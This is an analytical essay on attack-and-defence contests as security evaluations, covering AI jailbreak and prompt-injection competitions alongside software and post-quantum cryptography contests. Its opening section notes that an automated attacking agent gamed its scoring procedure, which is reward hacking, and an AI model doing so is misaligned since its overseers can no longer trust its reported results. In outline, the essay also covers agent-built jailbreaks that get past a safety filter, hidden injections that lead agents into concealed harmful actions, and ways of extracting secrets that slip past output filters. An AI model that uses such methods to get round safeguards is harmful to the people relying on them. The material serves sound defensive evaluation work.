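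In one experiment, the agent practised attacking a single safety filter, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, with one harmful request. Its best algorithm got 80% of 40 new requests past the filter, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. A second, independent run reached 75%. In another experiment, agents practised on unrelated models by forcing them to produce random text. The resulting algorithms then succeeded in 100% of 50 test cases against MetaSecAlign 70B, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after automatic tuning. The attacks in these test cases only had to make the model print a fixed word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action.

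The agents had never seen MetaSecAlign when they developed their attack, so it was a better general-purpose attack rather than an adaptive one in the usual sense. This suggests that the published algorithms had been weak tests. The agents mostly recombined known methods and adjusted their settings, and their algorithms need full access to the model's parameters, which attackers of a commercial service do not have.

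Attackers can also overfit. Late in one run, the agent began to exploit the scoring procedure, for example by trying many random starting points and reusing its previous best answer. This raised its practice score sharply but did not help on the unseen cases. Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem with their reinforcement-learning attacker, which raised its score by repeating the target words many times. They checked every successful attack by hand. A contest that uses automated attackers therefore needs to test both attackers and defenders on unseen cases.

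The choice between a fixed attack and an adaptive search can also change how systems compare. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. Among the prompts that each model answered, one-shot persuasion succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, respectively, and an adaptive search succeeded 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1% of the time. A contest that used only one-shot persuasion would have made Fable 5.1 look more than ten times as vulnerable as Fable 5, although the search found only a small difference between them.

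*Claudini* proposes that attacks developed by agents should become the minimum test for any new defence. In a contest, organisers can also give every entry the same agent, instructions and computing budget, while the agent adapts its attack to each one. This would help them test defences severely and on equal terms. However, entrants could prepare by running the same agent on their own defences, so organisers would have to change or withhold it, as with any other set of attacks.

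Organisers would also need to check that the agent or search program is strong enough to be informative. *APEX* (2026), which presents an agent defence, tried AutoDojo's adaptive attack on AgentDojo tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attack did little better than AgentDojo's original attacks, so the paper left it out of its reported adaptive tests and explained why. *APEX* is right that withstanding a weak attack is poor evidence of robustness, and it limits the finding to that attack and model. But if developers decide which adaptive attacks to report after seeing the results, readers cannot tell whether an attack was left out because it was weak or because its results were inconvenient. Contest organisers can prevent this by naming the attackers and their budgets in advance, and by publishing every result beside that of the undefended model.

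## Contests in which attackers and defenders answer each other

Most adaptive tests end once the attacker has broken the defence. In a two-sided contest, people compete on both sides, and defenders may get a chance to respond. With every step included, it runs as follows:

1. Defenders submit their systems, and the organisers reject any that no longer do their normal job.
2. Attackers probe the systems in a practice period that does not affect their scores.
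3. Attackers make their scored attempts, and the organisers check which ones succeeded.
4. Defenders see the successful attacks and may repair their systems.
5. Attackers gain points for new breaches, while defenders lose points for breaches and for blocking legitimate use.
6. The next round begins with the repaired systems.

Many contests leave out some of these steps. The AI Cyber Challenge tested patches on rival teams' exploits, and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge tested detectors on trojans made with one entrant's method. Neither contest gave both sides repeated chances to respond.

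### What organisers have to decide

A single round takes few resources to run and lets every attacker face the same finished defences. Several rounds are needed to test whether a defender can repair one flaw without creating another, but they also give defenders time to fit their defences to the opponents they keep meeting.

Organisers also decide how much attackers may see. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave an AI attacker 15 attempts to make an AI agent break a rule of its task. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when it could read its earlier attempts and the agent's replies, but in none of 36 when it could not. A contest that hid the replies would have given the same agents a perfect score.

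Organisers can count a breach once, however often the attack works, or count how often attackers succeed. Counting once suits a software flaw, because anyone can exploit it repeatedly once someone has found it. Counting every success suits a language model, because its replies vary between attempts, but it lets an attacker raise their score by repeating one trick.

How a contest penalises over-blocking can decide the winner. Suppose defence A stops 95% of attacks and keeps 80% of the system's usefulness, while defence B stops 85% and keeps 98%. If organisers require defences to keep at least 75% of usefulness and then rank them by attacks stopped, A wins by ten points. If they multiply the two figures, B wins by 83% to 76%. A minimum standard is easier to explain, but a defender safely above it has no reason to preserve more usefulness.

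### Build It, Break It, Fix It

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in writing secure software from scratch. The contest ran three times in 2015, with 116 teams in all. Most contestants had just taken a series of online courses in cybersecurity. In spring, teams wrote a program that recorded visitors' movements around an art gallery and protected the record from snooping and forgery. In autumn, they wrote programs for a cash machine and its bank, which had to communicate securely over a network that an attacker controlled.

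Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. Builders first earned points for correct and fast programs. Breakers could then read every program's source code, and they reported flaws by submitting tests that the organisers' software ran automatically. Builders lost 25 points for each ordinary error, 50 for each crash that violated memory safety, and 100 for each security breach.

In the last phase, builders could recover points by showing that several reports described the same flaw. If five breakers reported one ordinary error using different tests, the builder at first lost 125 points, but a single fix that made all five tests pass reduced the loss to 25. The breakers then split those 25 points, getting five each. This rule gave breakers a reason to look for flaws that others would miss, and it spared the organisers from sorting thousands of reports by hand.

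The rule depended on builders making the effort, and many did not.

| | Spring 2015 | Autumn 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 24,796 | 3,701 |
| Reports accepted | 9,482 | 2,482 |
| Fixes submitted | 375 | 166 |
| Accepted reports covered by those fixes | 2,252 | 966 |

Most of the teams with the largest penalties had fixed nothing. Ruef and colleagues suspect that teams far from the lead had little to gain from fixing flaws, and that students on the course needed only a pass mark. Because the penalties therefore measured persistence as well as code quality, Ruef and colleagues looked instead at whether breakers had found any security flaw in a program. Breakers found at least one in 12 of the 16 programs written in C or C++, languages that leave memory safety to the programmer.

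Breakers also responded to the scoring. In the spring contest, they earned most of their points from ordinary errors, which were plentiful. For the autumn contest, the organisers cut the number of these errors a team could report in each program from ten to five, and set a task with fewer opportunities for trivial mistakes. Security flaws then made up a larger share of the breakers' scores.

Nobody attacked the fixed programs, despite the contest's name. The organisers checked that each fix dealt with only one flaw, but a fix could still have stopped the reported tests and left a related attack open. Many of the patches in the AI Cyber Challenge had this problem.

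### The SaTML capture-the-flag contest

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers put a random six-character secret in a chatbot's instructions, and attackers tried to extract it. The chatbots used either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Defenders could add their own instructions and two filters for the chatbot's replies, a short program and a language model.

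Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44 after checking that the chatbots could still answer questions from standard benchmarks. Defenders could practise on similar questions but did not see the final ones. The organisers also read the defences and chatted with the defended chatbots, so they could disqualify any defence that passed the benchmarks but made the chatbot useless in ordinary conversation.

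Attackers could practise without limit on copies of the defences with different secrets. In the scored phase, each chat they started with a defence reduced the reward for breaking it, and they had ten guesses at its secret. Defenders could not change their defences after the attacks began.

Attackers broke all 44 defences. How bad this looks depends on the unit of counting.

| Unit | Total | Successful attacks | Share |
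|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4% |
| Pairings of an attacking team with a defence it tried | 1,186 | 610 | 51% |
| Defences | 44 | 44 | 100% |

The 4% alone can make the defences look stronger than they were, because a determined attacker can start another chat. The organisers ranked defences by how many teams had broken them, and a team counted the same whether it needed one chat or fifty.

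The three winning defences all used decoys, which are false secrets that the chatbot may reveal instead of the real one. The best attackers learned to recognise the decoys and get past them. Debenedetti and colleagues still think that decoys probably work better than protecting the secret directly, and suggest looking for ways to make such defences harder to defeat.

Debenedetti and colleagues are more pessimistic about filters. The defenders knew which six characters to block, yet attackers got the chatbots to express them in forms the filters missed. Most companies would find filtering harder, because they need to block a topic or another customer's data, neither of which is a single known string. Some filters even helped attackers, because a chatbot might respond differently when its reply contained the real secret. Attackers could then check a possible secret without using one of their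 ten guesses. The researchers therefore advise developers to test how a defence affects the whole system.

The contest's narrow task also affected the ranking. Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions. According to one winning team, Llama 2 leaked the secret more readily, but usually in a simple form that a filter could catch, while GPT-3.5 could follow an attacker's more elaborate requests to disguise it. Debenedetti and colleagues caution that many entries suited only six-character secrets, so the ranking might not hold for longer or less exact information.

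### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Amazon's 2025 contest gave attackers and defenders several chances to respond to each other. Five university teams built AI coding assistants from the same Amazon model, and another five built programs to attack them (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations with every defender, for a total of 5,000. Each conversation could include up to five requests.

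An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. A program searched the code for flaws. If it found none, three security experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had complied with a malicious request. Teams used the labelled conversations to improve their systems for the next tournament.

After the first tournament, attackers asked for a chance to study the defences, so Amazon added 200 unscored conversations to each pairing before the scored ones. An attack program could adapt by itself between the two stages, but its developers could not retrain or adjust it. Amazon also hid the teams' identities and shuffled them for each tournament, because it wanted methods that worked broadly rather than ones tailored to a single opponent.

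Amazon adjusted both sides' scores to discourage easy ways of winning. It tested each assistant's usefulness on held-out tasks and sharply reduced the assistant's defence score if it did worse than the original model. It also reduced an attacker's score if the attacker's successful attacks against a defender were too similar to each other.

One of the judging rules may still have encouraged over-blocking. Amazon told the experts to focus on the request so that they wouldn't have to study every piece of code. If the request was malicious, any code in the reply counted as a breach, even if it was harmless. An assistant therefore lost the conversation if it offered safe alternative code, but not if it refused. The usefulness tests could offset this only if they included legitimate requests that looked suspicious.

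AlquistCoder, from the Czech Technical University, won the last round before the finals (AIC FEE CTU, *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). In the finals, which admitted four teams on each side, it finished second among the defenders (AIC FEE CTU, *CTU's Team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals*), behind PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios*, 2025). PurpCorn-PLAN may have made better repairs, but a different set of attackers or chance could also have changed the order.

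Amazon has since given usefulness more weight. In its *Call for Proposals* for the second edition, Amazon planned to rank defenders on how much they improved the assistant's coding as well as its security. Attackers would also have to simulate ordinary users, and would earn points for how human these users seemed and how useful the applications they built were. If ordinary and malicious conversations look alike, a defender will find it harder to win by refusing anything unusual. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* mentions six tournament rounds between the opening bootcamp and the final. Amazon scheduled the final for September 2026 and the winners' announcement for October.

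### Security Arena in 2026

Jain and colleagues have already published results from a comparable contest, Security Arena, which they ran in March and April 2026. Teams submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, and the organisers added a basic attacker and a basic defender. Every entry used the same language model, gpt-oss-20b, so teams competed on the instructions and software they built around it. They practised on ten tasks, and the organisers scored their entries on 21 others. In one of these, the agent summarised reviews of a scientific paper, and the attacker tried to get a rejected paper accepted.

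The scored rounds produced 18,422 battles, each with up to ten attempts. Attackers won 20% of the battles in which the defence worked properly. Their success rate ranged from 5.7% against the best defence to 32.2% against the worst, compared with 29.6% against the organisers' basic version. Teams could therefore improve security a great deal without changing the model, although several barely improved it.

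The defence with the 5.7% attack success rate crashed, timed out or returned an error in about half its battles, and Jain and colleagues left those battles out of their main analysis. The contest had originally recorded such failures as wins for the attacker. By that rule, the defence's rate is about 53%, the worst of all. If failures count as successful defences, its rate is 2.8%, the best. Organisers need to decide how to count failures before the contest, because an agent that crashes reveals nothing but also doesn't do its job.

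Jain and colleagues measured usefulness separately. The median team answered 96.6% of ordinary requests helpfully at the first attempt, and usefulness was almost unrelated to security. One team kept attackers to 8.5% and still answered 97.8% of ordinary requests helpfully, so good security did not require blocking many ordinary requests. But these requests came from the practice tasks, and another language model judged the answers. The records also do not confirm that teams used the same version of their defence in both tests.

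### Whether defenders improve only against opponents they have met

A defender who makes a repair after every successful attack may become more secure in general or may only learn to stop those particular attackers. The contests provide very little evidence about which happens. In Build It, Break It, Fix It, no new breakers attacked the repaired programs, and the SaTML defenders could not make repairs. Security Arena held out its scored tasks, but Jain and colleagues do not report a test with newly recruited attackers.

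Amazon's tournaments repeatedly pitted the same group of teams against each other. Hiding the teams' identities made it harder to prepare for one opponent, but a defender could still overfit to the habits of all five attackers. A rising defence score alone would not show general improvement, because the attackers were changing too.

Organisers of repeated tournaments could test whether defences improve only against familiar opponents if they kept each team's early and final defences. Suppose a team's early defence stops 60% of attacks from the contest's own attackers and 60% from new attackers. If its final defence stops 90% of attacks from the contest's attackers but only 65% from the new ones, most of the improvement applies only to familiar opponents. Organisers should run the same attack programs against both defences, giving each program the same number of attempts and letting it adapt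 to the defence it faces.

There are indirect reasons to expect defences to overfit somewhat in these contests. TrojAI's detectors got better at finding trojans from earlier rounds but did poorly on trojans from later ones. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each as both attacker and defender. Against any one defender, the three attackers together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best attacker alone. Some of the increase came from having three times as many battles. Still, a defender that fixed only the weaknesses one attacker had found would have remained open to many of the others' attacks.

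Attackers also fitted their attacks to particular opponents. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks without changes. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the original model but in only 12% on the other two models. Running one contest's successful attacks on next year's defences would therefore be a much weaker test than letting the attackers search again.

### How the entrants affect the ranking

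Two-sided contests depend on good attackers, and organisers cannot be sure of attracting them. Controlling for team size and choice of task, Ruef and colleagues found that breakers in Build It, Break It, Fix It who had also built an acceptable program discovered about five more security flaws than those who had not. Each additional team member was associated with roughly one more flaw. A defence could therefore have no reported flaws because only small or inexperienced teams examined it.

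A record of blocked attacks does not reveal this problem. *ACEA* (2026), which presents a platform for such contests, proposes a partial solution. When a defence blocks an attack, the platform still runs the attack on the undefended model and scores the response, but does not show the response to the attacker. The score indicates how strong the attack was and provides a baseline for the model without the defence.

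The choice of attackers can also change how defenders rank. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tied as defenders when GPT-5.4 attacked, since it succeeded in 6.7% of battles against each. When Gemini attacked, GPT-5.4 ranked well ahead, because Gemini succeeded in 6.7% of battles against GPT-5.4 and 22.9% against itself. The ranking depends just as much on the tasks. In a larger follow-up, attackers obtained another user's secret from Opus in 30 of 60 battles and from Gemini in 3. When they forged reviewers' scores for a paper, they fooled Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and Opus in none.

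Attackers who can choose their targets may concentrate on the easy ones. At SaTML, 65 teams attacked 44 defences but tried only about 41% of the possible pairings, so the average defence faced about 27 teams. Because the ranking counted how many teams had broken each defence, a defence could benefit from being ignored. The organisers tried to prevent this by cutting the reward for breaking a defence by 15% each time another team broke it, which left a fifth of the original reward after ten teams. Ruef and colleagues similarly limited the number of reports about each program and made breakers share points for the same flaw. Amazon avoided the problem by assigning every attacker to every defender. This was practical with five teams on each side but would be harder with SaTML's 2,860 possible pairings.

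If teams may enter on both sides, some defenders face easier opposition even when every attacker is paired with every defence. At SaTML, two of the three winning defence teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, were also among the three winning attack teams. Teams earned nothing for breaking their own defences, so each of these two defences faced one fewer of the strongest attackers than most of its rivals.

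## Long open attack periods and standing prizes

Two-sided contests usually last a few weeks and depend on the attackers who are free at the time. Cryptographers also use a slower method, in which the designers of a system publish everything about it except users' secret keys, and anyone may attack it for as long as they like. If somebody finds a serious flaw, the designers repair the system or the organisers drop it. Attackers can try ideas that nobody had when the contest began and build on each other's published results.

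NIST has run several contests this way, including the ones that produced AES, a widely used cipher, and SHA-3, a hash function. In December 2016, it asked for systems that could withstand quantum computers, because many current methods of exchanging keys and signing documents online rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve.

### How NIST ran its rounds

*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIST chose which systems to standardise. NIST received 82 submissions by November 2017 and accepted 69. It posted these online for anyone to examine, then narrowed them to 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. Seven of the 15 were finalists, which NIST thought most likely to be ready soon, and eight were alternates, many of which needed more study. In July 2022, NIST chose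 four systems to standardise and kept four others for a fourth round.

Entrants had to show that their systems were at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. NIST estimated that breaking that cipher would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations, far more than any computer could perform. Researchers therefore seldom carry out their attacks in full. They calculate how many operations an attack would need, so they can show that a system falls short of the requirement long before anyone could break it in practice.

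NIST responded to attacks according to how much damage they did. When researchers broke one version of HQC, a system for exchanging keys, its designers removed that version and stayed in the contest. Two attacks cast doubt on the highest security level claimed for some versions of SPHINCS+, a signature system. NIST still selected SPHINCS+, but said it would take the attacks into account when choosing which versions to standardise. NIST dropped GeMSS, another signature system, after an attack undermined its basic design.

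### Rainbow and SIKE

Researchers broke two better-known candidates in 2022. Rainbow was a system for digital signatures, and SIKE was a system for exchanging keys.

| | Rainbow | SIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Designers first published the underlying idea | 2005 | 2011 |
| Entered NIST's process | 2017 | 2017 |
| Status when broken | One of three signature finalists | Promoted to the fourth round 25 days earlier |
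| Time to break the smallest version | 53 hours on a laptop (second-round version) | About one hour on a single processor core |

Rainbow's security had been declining for some time. Beullens (2022) recounts in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that work on attacking Rainbow and its predecessors seemed to level off after 2008, until NIST's contest revived that work. During the second round, researchers improved the known attacks and Rainbow's designers made its keys slightly larger. In the third round, Beullens reduced the estimated computation needed to break the smallest version by a factor of about a million. The designers replied that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements.

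His next attack recovered the secret key of the smallest second-round version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. He estimated that breaking the third-round version would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop. NIST then dropped Rainbow, because a secure version might have had no advantage over the simpler system it was based on.

SIKE had a much cleaner record. In June 2020, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein counted only three second-round candidates that had lost no security since the contest began. SIKE was one of them, although he worried that it was too new. NIST had similar doubts two years later, when Alagic and colleagues called SIKE promising but in need of further study. They also discussed attacks that exploit extra information the two parties exchange in SIDH, the method SIKE is based on. These attacks had weakened some variants of SIDH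 but had not affected SIKE.

Later that month, Castryck and Decru used that extra information to break SIKE itself in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. A user called Doge Protocol (2022) posted the result on NIST's public forum on 30 July. Because Castryck and Decru had published their code, others could check the attack at once. Sutherland's slides, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022), are dated two days after the forum post and give a time of about 20 hours for the largest version, so larger keys would have helped little. The Hacker News (2022) quotes David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, as accepting that the attack breaks SIKE.

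The extra years of scrutiny were clearly worthwhile, because Rainbow might have become a standard if NIST had chosen from the finalists in July 2020. But a system's survival until a given date was only weak evidence that it was secure. Rainbow was public for about 17 years before the practical attack, and for some of that time few people were making progress against it. SIKE went from an almost spotless record to a complete break within a month. NIST had partly prepared for such surprises by selecting SPHINCS+, which may remain safe if a new attack breaks the other systems it chose, because its security rests on different assumptions.

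### How much survival is worth

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, followed all 69 of NIST's first-round candidates. Researchers broke 20 of them during that round. In a post announcing the paper, Bernstein (2023) gave the share broken by November 2023:

| Group | Share broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|
| All first-round candidates | 48% |
| Candidates still unbroken after the first round | 25% |
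| Candidates that NIST picked for the second round | 36% |

He counted a candidate as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128. Some of these may still be too hard to break in practice. He judged the versions submitted in 2017 and ignored later repairs.

Candidates that survived the first round were safer than the original group. Researchers broke 29% of the candidates in roughly the first year, then 25% of the survivors over nearly five years, or about 6% a year. That rate is still high for systems meant to protect secrets for decades. The true risk may be higher, because researchers have less reason to attack candidates that NIST has dropped, so some of those may be unbroken only because few people have tried.

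The candidates NIST picked might also have done worse than the unbroken candidates as a whole because they got more attention from attackers. By picking them, NIST showed attackers which systems were worth their time. Alternatively, NIST may have favoured features, such as speed, that made a system easier to break. It is impossible to tell from the percentages alone which explanation is right.

Bernstein points out that any organiser who rejects broken systems will appear to have a perfect record at selection time. The record becomes informative only after attackers have had more time. He does not conclude that competitions are a bad idea, and in a later paper (Bernstein, 2024) he writes that he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without one. He adds that surprisingly few researchers have studied how well different selection methods work.

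### A prize for lasting 90 days

The bird-or-bicycle contest proposed in 2018 was meant to become an open contest of this kind after its warm-up. To show how easily a defence could overfit to the warm-up's three fixed attacks, Brown and colleagues wrote one that did. It added a little random noise to each image and hid the classifier's confidence. These changes completely stopped two of the three attacks without addressing the underlying weakness. One of those attacks relied on the classifier answering consistently, and the other relied on access to changes in its confidence.

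The main contest was to have no end date. Under the proposed rules, defenders would publish their code and trained models, and the organisers would release all new attacks at the end of each week. A new defence could enter only if it withstood every attack already submitted. A defence could still overfit to the old attacks, but attackers could then design new ones specifically for it.

A review board would choose the most promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one. Teams could also fund the prize for breaking their own defence. The first of these defences to go unbroken for 90 days would win half the total prize pool. Before paying, the organisers would recheck every failed attack, including images that the human judges had rejected as unclear.

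Ninety days is short by the standards of cryptography, where Rainbow and SIKE each lasted more than four years in NIST's process. If attackers have the same chance of breaking a defence each day and need two years on average, the defence has an 88% chance of lasting 90 days.

The rule also favours luck when many defences compete. Suppose ten weak defences each take attackers an average of 60 days to break, independently of one another. Each has a 22% chance of lasting 90 days, but there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If the organisers required a full year, the chance of at least one surviving would fall to about 2%. A winner chosen from many defences therefore needs a longer test than a defence entered alone.

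### Public attacks on AI agents

AI companies and government institutes now sponsor large public contests in which anyone can attack AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosts the largest of these on its website. Its contests last weeks instead of years, but it repeats them with new tasks and models.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025 and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by trying to make agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The contest covered 22 models and 44 tasks, and attackers made every model fail on every type of violation they tried. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly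 to the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest limited to hidden attacks. In most of the 41 tasks, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

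The number of attempts greatly affected what the contest could find. If each attempt on Opus had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a contest with 100 attempts would have had a 61% chance of finding no successful attack. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus and broke it in 13 of the 37 tasks in the main results.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the contest ended before attackers ran out of successful attacks. But they may not have kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and participants could reuse one idea with small changes. One person submitted a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 tasks.

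Attackers had some advantages they would usually lack. They saw the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked for the companies' extra filters to be turned off. However, attackers could not continue an attack over several turns, which they might be able to do in ordinary use. The success rates are useful for comparing models under these rules, but Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating them as measures of security in real deployments.

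### Using one contest's attacks in the next test

Organisers can save the successful attacks and run them on other models. After the 2025 contest, its organisers selected 4,700 attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Models failed on 20% to 60% of the types of violation after one attempt per type, and most failed on nearly all types after ten. The organisers planned to release the test cases publicly, along with a private leaderboard meant to prevent overfitting to known attacks, which they planned to update through later contests.

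Dziemian and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,679 attacks. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Organisers who want attacks that stay useful should therefore include the strongest models they can, even if attackers seldom beat them.

Saved attacks still become less informative as developers release new models. They succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The newer model may well be more secure, but the rate could also have dropped because nobody had designed these attacks for it. Some attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model that those attacks had originally beaten, so a single replay can make a model look safer than it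 is.

Gray Swan has continued the series to get fresh attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists one edition in late 2025 and five between January and August 2026. It also describes a three-week bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection, for attacks on agents in the form customers use. That bounty should show how well the complete products resist attack, including any protections outside the model.

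### Prizes and attackers' effort

The two agent contests each offered about $86 in prize money per participant. At the $125 an hour that Schneier used in 1998 for a competent analyst, this would buy about 40 minutes' work. Participants may also have entered for practice, reputation or enjoyment, and the organisers did not divide the money equally. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. If a few of them had been unavailable that month, the models might have looked considerably safer.

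Academic researchers also have a career incentive to attack published systems, since breaking a well-known one can help them advance. Castryck and Decru (2023) presented their attack on SIKE at Eurocrypt, a major cryptography conference. NIST attracted such researchers to its contest by publishing the systems in full and making clear that the winners would become standards. A company with an obscure product would probably have to pay much more to get the same attention.

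Microsoft also offered a $50,000 prize for breaking a reduced version of SIKE. A prize for an easier target can attract people who would not attempt the full system, and it may reveal gradual progress before the full system is in danger. Microsoft's prize gave little protection against the 2022 attack, which used a new idea that worked at every size. According to Sutherland, the attack solved Microsoft's challenge in less than five minutes and broke the full-size versions within hours.

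As with the short cracking contests, an unclaimed prize alone doesn't show whether the defence was strong or the attackers were few. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks was more informative, because the company also published the number of participants and an estimate of the hours they spent. Organisers of a standing prize could publish the same figures every few months, along with any partial breaks, so that readers could see whether attackers were still working on the defence.

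### Disclosure and changing systems

NIST's contest could be completely open because the candidates were not yet standards. When Beullens broke Rainbow, designers and users could learn from his paper before NIST had recommended the system. But many of the AI models in Gray Swan's contests are already in public use, so criminals could copy any attack the organisers published.

Dziemian and colleagues compromised by publishing their test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any of the closed commercial models. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the full set to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Outside researchers can ask to have a model tested on the hidden attacks but cannot freely study them. The companies can use their share to improve their models,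 but training on it may fix only those attacks and close variants.

The other difficulty is that AI systems change quickly. CAISI, which helped to analyse the contest, calls security evaluation a "continuously moving target" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In cryptography, a design can stay nearly the same for years while evidence about it accumulates. In May 2026, NIST moved nine more signature systems into a third round after 18 months of public attacks in the second, according to Quantum Computing Report. An AI company may replace its model several times in 18 months.

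A year of monthly contests on a succession of models therefore doesn't test any one model as thoroughly as a year of attacks on it would. Some of the evidence carries over, because models from the same company tended to share weaknesses in the 2025 contest. To learn how much carries over, organisers could keep one old version of each agent open to attack alongside the current one. If attackers kept finding new ways to beat the old version long after its release, that would suggest how much a few weeks of attacks on the current version had missed.
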